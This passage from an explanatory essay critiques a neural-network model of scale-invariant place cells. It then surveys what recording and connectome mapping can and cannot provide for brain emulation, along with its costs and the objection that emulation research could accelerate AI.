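| All to all, with sparsity penalty | 10,000 | 4 | 0.88 | −0.69 to 0.88 |
| Local | 1,900 | 26 | 0.76 | −0.09 to 0.89 |
| Local and shared | 19 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

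The middle columns show results for networks with 100 intermediate units. Only the shared weights gave both many place cells and a consistently strong relation between width and distance. The learned weights alternated in sign, much like the derivative in Howard's model.

Alipour and colleagues describe the finding as "quite robust" to changes in the settings. The correlation was robust when place cells appeared, but in several settings some runs produced none. With one penalty on large weights, the three runs had a mean of 23.67 place cells and a standard error of 23.67, which is possible only if one run produced 71 and the other two produced none. Networks with 50 intermediate units produced no place cells in any run.

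The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible. The printed formula passes each unit's activity through a sigmoid function, which turns zero into 0.5 and any positive value into a number above 0.5. The intermediate units can't have negative activity, so their average after the sigmoid can't fall below 0.5. When the target is 0.1 or 0.3, the penalty is therefore smallest when every unit is silent. If the code follows the formula, the penalty pushes the layer towards silence at those settings, which the researchers say they designed it to avoid.

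### How much the connections determine in advance

The strong correlation follows almost entirely from the design. The researchers spaced the decay rates logarithmically between 0.001 and 0.1, so each is about 4.8% higher than the one before. Every rate in one neighbourhood is therefore the same multiple of the corresponding rate in another. If two intermediate units apply the same weights to their neighbourhoods, their responses must be stretched copies of each other, as with the pair of decays that moved from 69 to 139 mm. This holds for any 19 weights, including random ones, except at the edges of the layer, where some neighbours are missing. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* likewise attributes a related model's behaviour under rescaling to the logarithmic spacing of its rates.

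The network learned the shape that gets stretched. Guided only by reconstruction and the penalties, training found weights that produce a single clean bump, which random weights usually would not. This is a real result, but a smaller one than learning scale invariance would be. Better evidence for learned scale invariance comes from a network without connection constraints, which reached a correlation of 0.98 with one intermediate penalty on large weights. However, it had only about 14 place cells, and penalties ten times stronger or weaker gave 0.60 and 0.68. Correlation is also a weak test, because widths equal to 50 mm plus a tenth of the distance would correlate perfectly with distance but still violate Weber's law, which requires the ratio of width to distance to stay constant.

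The same reasoning applies to the test on a longer track. After training on a 180 cm track, the model produced place cells with peaks up to 300 cm. It needed no further training because additional units could apply the same 19 weights to integrators that decay more slowly. In a circular arena 80 cm in radius, the team copied the trained layer eight times and made each copy respond to a different range of directions. The resulting cells resembled those recorded from animals, but the researchers had supplied the directional tuning.

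Another experiment supplied velocity as an ordinary input, using dF/dt = −sF + v. No place cells appeared with any combination of settings, and the equation shows why this version has trouble. When the rat stops, v is zero, so activity leaks away although the rat hasn't moved. Activity also depends on the rat's speed. With s at 0.5 per second, a 100 mm run brings the unit's activity to about 63 at 50 mm/s and about 79 at 100 mm/s.

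Alipour and colleagues conclude that modulation by velocity might be critical for scale-invariant place cells. That is reasonable for leaky integrators, but the training data made the comparison harder than necessary for units that add up velocity. The researchers calculated velocities between randomly chosen points on the track, so the simulated animal jumped around unlike a real rat. This doesn't affect the modulated units, because their activity depends only on position, but units that add up velocity might do better with realistic running. Continuous attractor networks, an older family of models, do produce place cells by using velocity to move a bump of activity across a sheet of neurons, though their place fields don't widen with distance.

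### Whether a brain could work this way

Some of the model's components have counterparts in animals. Researchers have found cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex of rodents and primates whose activity decays exponentially after an event, at many different rates. This region sends signals to the hippocampus. Alipour and colleagues cite earlier modelling showing that calcium dynamics inside a neuron could produce decays lasting up to several minutes, and suggesting that acetylcholine could adjust the rate. For place cells, acetylcholine or some other signal would have to follow the animal's speed closely. If the signal lagged by a second, a rat's internal map would show it still moving after it had suddenly stopped.

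Shared weights are harder to find in a brain, because each hippocampal neuron would have to arrive at the same pattern through its own synapses, whereas a programmer can store 19 numbers once and use them everywhere. The model includes no mechanism for this. It is also a general brain model, not fitted to any individual rat, and the team judged its place cells largely by their resemblance to published recordings.

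In recent work, researchers have mostly built the pattern into their models. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Time-Scale Invariant Memory*, gave learning agents a memory with calculated weights. Tiganj also co-wrote the place-cell paper. In one task, modelled on an experiment with rats, agents had to classify intervals as long or short. Unlike agents with LSTMs, those with the calculated memory learned well across a wide range of timescales.

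In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) started with ordinary recurrent networks and added restrictions one at a time, including logarithmically spaced rates and the same pattern of weights repeated across units. These restrictions are close to Alipour's. On an artificial language of "letters", "words" and "sentences", the most restricted network learned faster with far fewer parameters. It also handled sequences at speeds that were not in its training data.

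Such results suggest why a brain might have these constraints, but they don't show how it gets them. Evolution could have specified the pattern of connections, or young animals could learn it, as in Alipour's model. Rats already have place cells when they first explore, at about 16 days old, which leaves little time for learning from exploration. Time cells might have trained the same connections earlier, though. If fields already widen in proportion to distance on a rat's first run in the dark, the hippocampus can't have learned to scale them from running along tracks.

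## What must be recorded and mapped to emulate a brain

An emulation of a rat, unlike Alipour's place-cell model, would need data from that particular rat: which of its neurons connect, how strong the connections are and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers would have to record the neurons while the rat is alive and map the synapses after it dies, because mapping them all requires cutting the brain into thin slices.

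### What Alipour's recording methods can measure

Scalp EEG, which Alipour and colleagues used in the 2016 study of ambiguous motion, measures timing precisely but gives very little spatial detail. A sensor can take 1,000 readings a second, but each reading sums the electrical effects of a huge number of cells. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a 64-sensor cap has one sensor for every 250 million neurons. EEG could help to check a finished emulation, which should produce the same rhythms as the original brain. But many wrong models would also produce those rhythms, and EEG can't show which synapse needs correcting.

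Alipour tested network models with in vitro recordings from the Beggs Lab, which places brain tissue on a grid of electrodes. In an earlier experiment there, Ito, Beggs and colleagues (2014) used 512 electrodes to record hundreds of neurons at once in cultured slices of mouse cortex and hippocampus, with timing finer than a millisecond. That is precise enough to pick out the spikes of single neurons, so someone building an emulation could learn how certain types of cell respond and how activity spreads among them. The slices have no senses or body and come from very young mice, so they contain almost nothing that an animal has learned, though they can help with the general rules of a model.

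To study coding in the hippocampus, Alipour's subject in the Newman Lab, researchers usually record from electrodes implanted in a rat or mouse as it moves. Bundles of fine wires typically pick up tens of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, modern silicon probes pick up hundreds to a few thousand, also with millisecond timing. With enough place cells, a researcher can work out where a rat is from the spikes alone. To emulate the hippocampus, the researcher would also need to know why each cell fires where it does, which depends on thousands of synapses that the electrodes don't detect.

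Optical methods cover more cells. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and researchers have recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex this way. But this usually captures only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes in many cells. Voltage imaging is fast enough, though so far only for tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish. As of the 2025 report, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Mammals are especially difficult because their brains scatter light, and the best microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep.

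There is no known talk in which Alipour discusses recording, connectomics or the feasibility of emulation.

### Whether preserved structure is enough

Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal, so it matters whether a brain could be emulated without recordings. Researchers can slice and image preserved tissue for years because it doesn't have to stay alive. If the tissue also shows how strong each synapse is and how each neuron behaves, a well-preserved brain contains everything an emulation needs. Otherwise, researchers have to record the brain while it is still alive.

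The best argument for structure is that long-term memories survive when brain activity stops. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the EEG goes flat, and the patient can later wake up with old memories intact. The memories must therefore have been in the brain's physical structure. There is also evidence that some of this structure can be read. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler, Köstinger, Martin and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. They found that larger synapses were stronger, in roughly direct proportion. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn such rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to mammals.

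But information can be present in tissue without being visible in an image. Electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, and receptors with different effects can look identical. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel so ordinary microscopes can show finer detail, lets researchers label particular proteins, though only a few in each round of imaging.

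The argument for recording is that many different brains could have the same wiring. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with a simulated "teacher" network that stood in for a brain. They gave "student" networks the same wiring but left the properties of the neurons and synapses unknown. The students often learned the teacher's task, but their neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When the researchers also trained the students to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the students' other neurons behaved like the teacher's too.

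If real brains are similar, emulating one would require some recordings, but far fewer than a complete set. That would be very good news for emulating mammal brains. But this is the optimistic case, because the students already had the right equations and lacked only the parameter values.

Recordings are also ambiguous, because different circuits can produce similar activity. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from crustaceans. More than 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, many with very different synapses. Stimulating one neuron at a time and seeing which others respond can help narrow down the possible circuits, since this reveals causes and not only correlations.

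### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Researchers published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986, including about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections. Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Deng wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

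The diagram doesn't show how the neurons work electrically. Many worm neurons use voltages that rise and fall smoothly instead of firing spikes. Researchers have measured the relevant ion channels in only a few cells, so OpenWorm, a simulation project that began in 2011, had to use values from other species.

The diagram also misses signals that don't use synapses. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time and imaged how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the releasing neuron isn't wired to. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

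The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the worm's neurons. Its builders checked five of their cell models against electrical recordings, then adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But it can't learn, and its connections may still be wrong, because the crustacean simulations showed that the wrong connections can produce the right activity.

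Recordings without wiring haven't been enough either. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, but these could predict activity for only about 20 seconds. If more data keeps reducing the error at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take roughly 30 times as many worms.

The worm research shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the better version of the structure argument. The 1986 diagram combined several worms and included hardly any molecular information. Between two worms of the same age and sex, 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ, so combining one worm's wiring with another's recordings doesn't give a model of either. A fair test would need a detailed molecular map of one worm, and recordings of the same worm to check the result.

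### Models built from the fly's wiring

Fruit flies provide better evidence for structure. Shiu, Sterne, Spiller and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons using a connectome from one adult female. All the neurons had the same electrical properties and differed only in their connections and in the transmitter each probably released, which the team inferred from microscope images. One adjustable number set the strength of all the synapses.

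When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity reached the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. About 90% of the predictions they could compare with experiments were correct, which is remarkable for such a crude model. But feeding and grooming are innate and depend on fairly direct routes from sensory to motor neurons, so the model's success is weak evidence about whether wiring would reveal what a fly has learned. The simulated brain is also silent until someone stimulates it, unlike a living one.

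*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp, Prakhya and colleagues, 2024) used a method closer to Alipour's, except that Alipour's networks were not constrained by real wiring. The team built a network from the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system and trained its unknown properties until it could detect motion in videos. They used no neural recordings in training, but the network's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

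Here the researchers used knowledge of what the circuit does in place of recordings. This works only for circuits whose function is known, and Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, points out in the McGovern Institute article that most circuits don't meet that condition. Cells of the same type also shared their properties, so the result is a model of fly brains in general. Neither team could have tested an emulation of the individual fly, because nobody had recorded its brain activity before slicing the brain.

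### Activity, wiring and memory in mice

In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) used calcium imaging to record the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of cortex. The resulting map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses, though people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

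Ding, Fahey, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to compare connected neurons with neurons that came close enough to connect but didn't. The connected ones tended to prefer similar visual features. So wiring carries information about function in a mammal, but only as a tendency across many cells, and an emulator needs the properties of each one. The mapped volume is also only about 0.2% of the brain, and most of its long-distance inputs come from neurons outside it.

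Memory is a harder test than vision because it differs most from one individual to another. Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, trained mice to associate a setting with a mild shock, or to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then put the mice into artificial hibernation for two days by activating a set of neurons. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) reports that firing rates fell by about 70% and more than half the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared. Afterwards, the mice remembered the shock or the food as well as mice that hadn't hibernated did.

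Large synapses were as likely to disappear as small ones, which is a problem for anyone hoping to read memories from synapse size. Synapses tended to survive if they were at terminals that contact several receiving cells, or in clusters linking neurons that had taken part in the memory. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* describes a comparison group that received long anaesthesia and a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. Those mice also lost many synapses, but they lost the clusters and the memories too. The clusters may be what preserves a memory, but the anaesthesia or the drug could have damaged it in some other way. Lin told GEN, in *Long-Term Memory Loss Secrets Revealed with Artificial Hibernation*, that the team had not yet proved a causal link.

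On balance the experiment favours the view that memories are stored in the brain's structure rather than its activity, since they survived a large fall in activity. It doesn't show that a mouse can remember with half its synapses missing, because the mice were tested after hibernation, when many synapses had had a chance to grow back. Many reappeared in the same places, so something in the tissue must have preserved their locations. A scan during hibernation that recorded only the remaining synapses could miss whatever preserved those locations.

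Finding a particular memory in a connectome would be difficult in any case. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) reports that neurons active during learning showed no strong preference for connecting with one another, so researchers can't locate a memory just by looking for neurons that are wired together. The Carboncopies Foundation's December 2025 newsletter mentions a $100,000 grand prize for decoding a non-trivial memory from static brain data. Decoding one would be the most direct evidence yet for the structure side.

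### The Brain Emulation Challenge

Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Research* calls the step from brain data to a working emulation "translation" and describes it as "almost non-existent". That is fair if translation means producing a model that demonstrably works like one individual's brain, but it understates the fly models a little, since they do simulate neural activity from wiring data. Philip Shiu presented one at Carboncopies' February 2025 workshop (Lifeboat Foundation, *A Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, 2025).

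The foundation says the main difficulty is that nobody knows the right answer for real tissue. If a model behaves wrongly, the fault could lie in the images, the tracing of the neurons or the estimates of synaptic strength. To avoid this, the organisers of the Brain Emulation Challenge create a virtual tissue sample containing a neural network they fully understand, then generate the data a researcher might collect from it. Contestants try to rebuild the network from those data, and the organisers can then score the result and identify each mistake. They plan to make the samples more realistic over time.

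The foundation compares this with ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that helped researchers improve computer vision. But ImageNet contained real photographs, while virtual tissue contains only the biology its designers thought to include, so a method could score perfectly on samples without neuropeptides and still fail on a worm. The challenge is more useful for ruling methods out, since one that can't recover a simple network with a known answer is unlikely to succeed on a real brain. It could also help with the dispute over recording if organisers gave some contestants only the images and others the images plus a sample of the network's activity.

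### Cost and time

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mouse and human neurons are also larger and harder to trace.

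Most of the expense has been in proofreading, which means correcting the software's mistakes. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites estimates by the British research charity Wellcome that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion to proofread. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut the cost of proofreading cubic-millimetre samples to about the cost of imaging them. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would be around $400–600 million.

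*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. It estimates that emulating a mouse would cost at least $1 billion, and that emulating a human would cost at least $10 billion and be possible in "about a decade or more". A chart in the same summary allows $100 billion for a human connectome alone. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect even a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years, so a timetable of about a decade looks optimistic for mammals.

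These figures also leave out much of the cost of emulating learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, points out that most emulation work treats synapses as fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new lasting memories. To add learning, researchers need to know how each type of synapse changes over hours and days. A scan captures only one moment, and no current method can follow all the synapses in a living brain. The essay estimates that a million laboratory measurements of these changes would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

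### The objection that emulation research would speed up AI

Some critics think the research is dangerous even if it never produces an emulation. To emulate a whole human brain, researchers would have to work out how parts of it learn and reason. AI companies could use those discoveries long before an emulation was complete, and might then build dangerous systems sooner. A working emulation of a trustworthy person might help keep AI safe, but the critics expect the harmful discoveries to come first.

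*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* includes a reply in an appendix written mostly by the AI model Claude. The reply attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and treats a $100 million investment in emulation as about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or less than a day of AI progress. The highest estimate is about four days.

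The reply is convincing about small projects in the near future but weaker against the objection itself, which concerns research that succeeds. The 3% comes largely from a period when neuroscientists knew little about the brain's learning rules, and the 7% assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to reveal those rules than a dollar spent elsewhere in the field. A project that set out to measure them would be much more likely to find them. Mapping the brain's wiring carries less of this risk, because a connectome doesn't show how synapses change.
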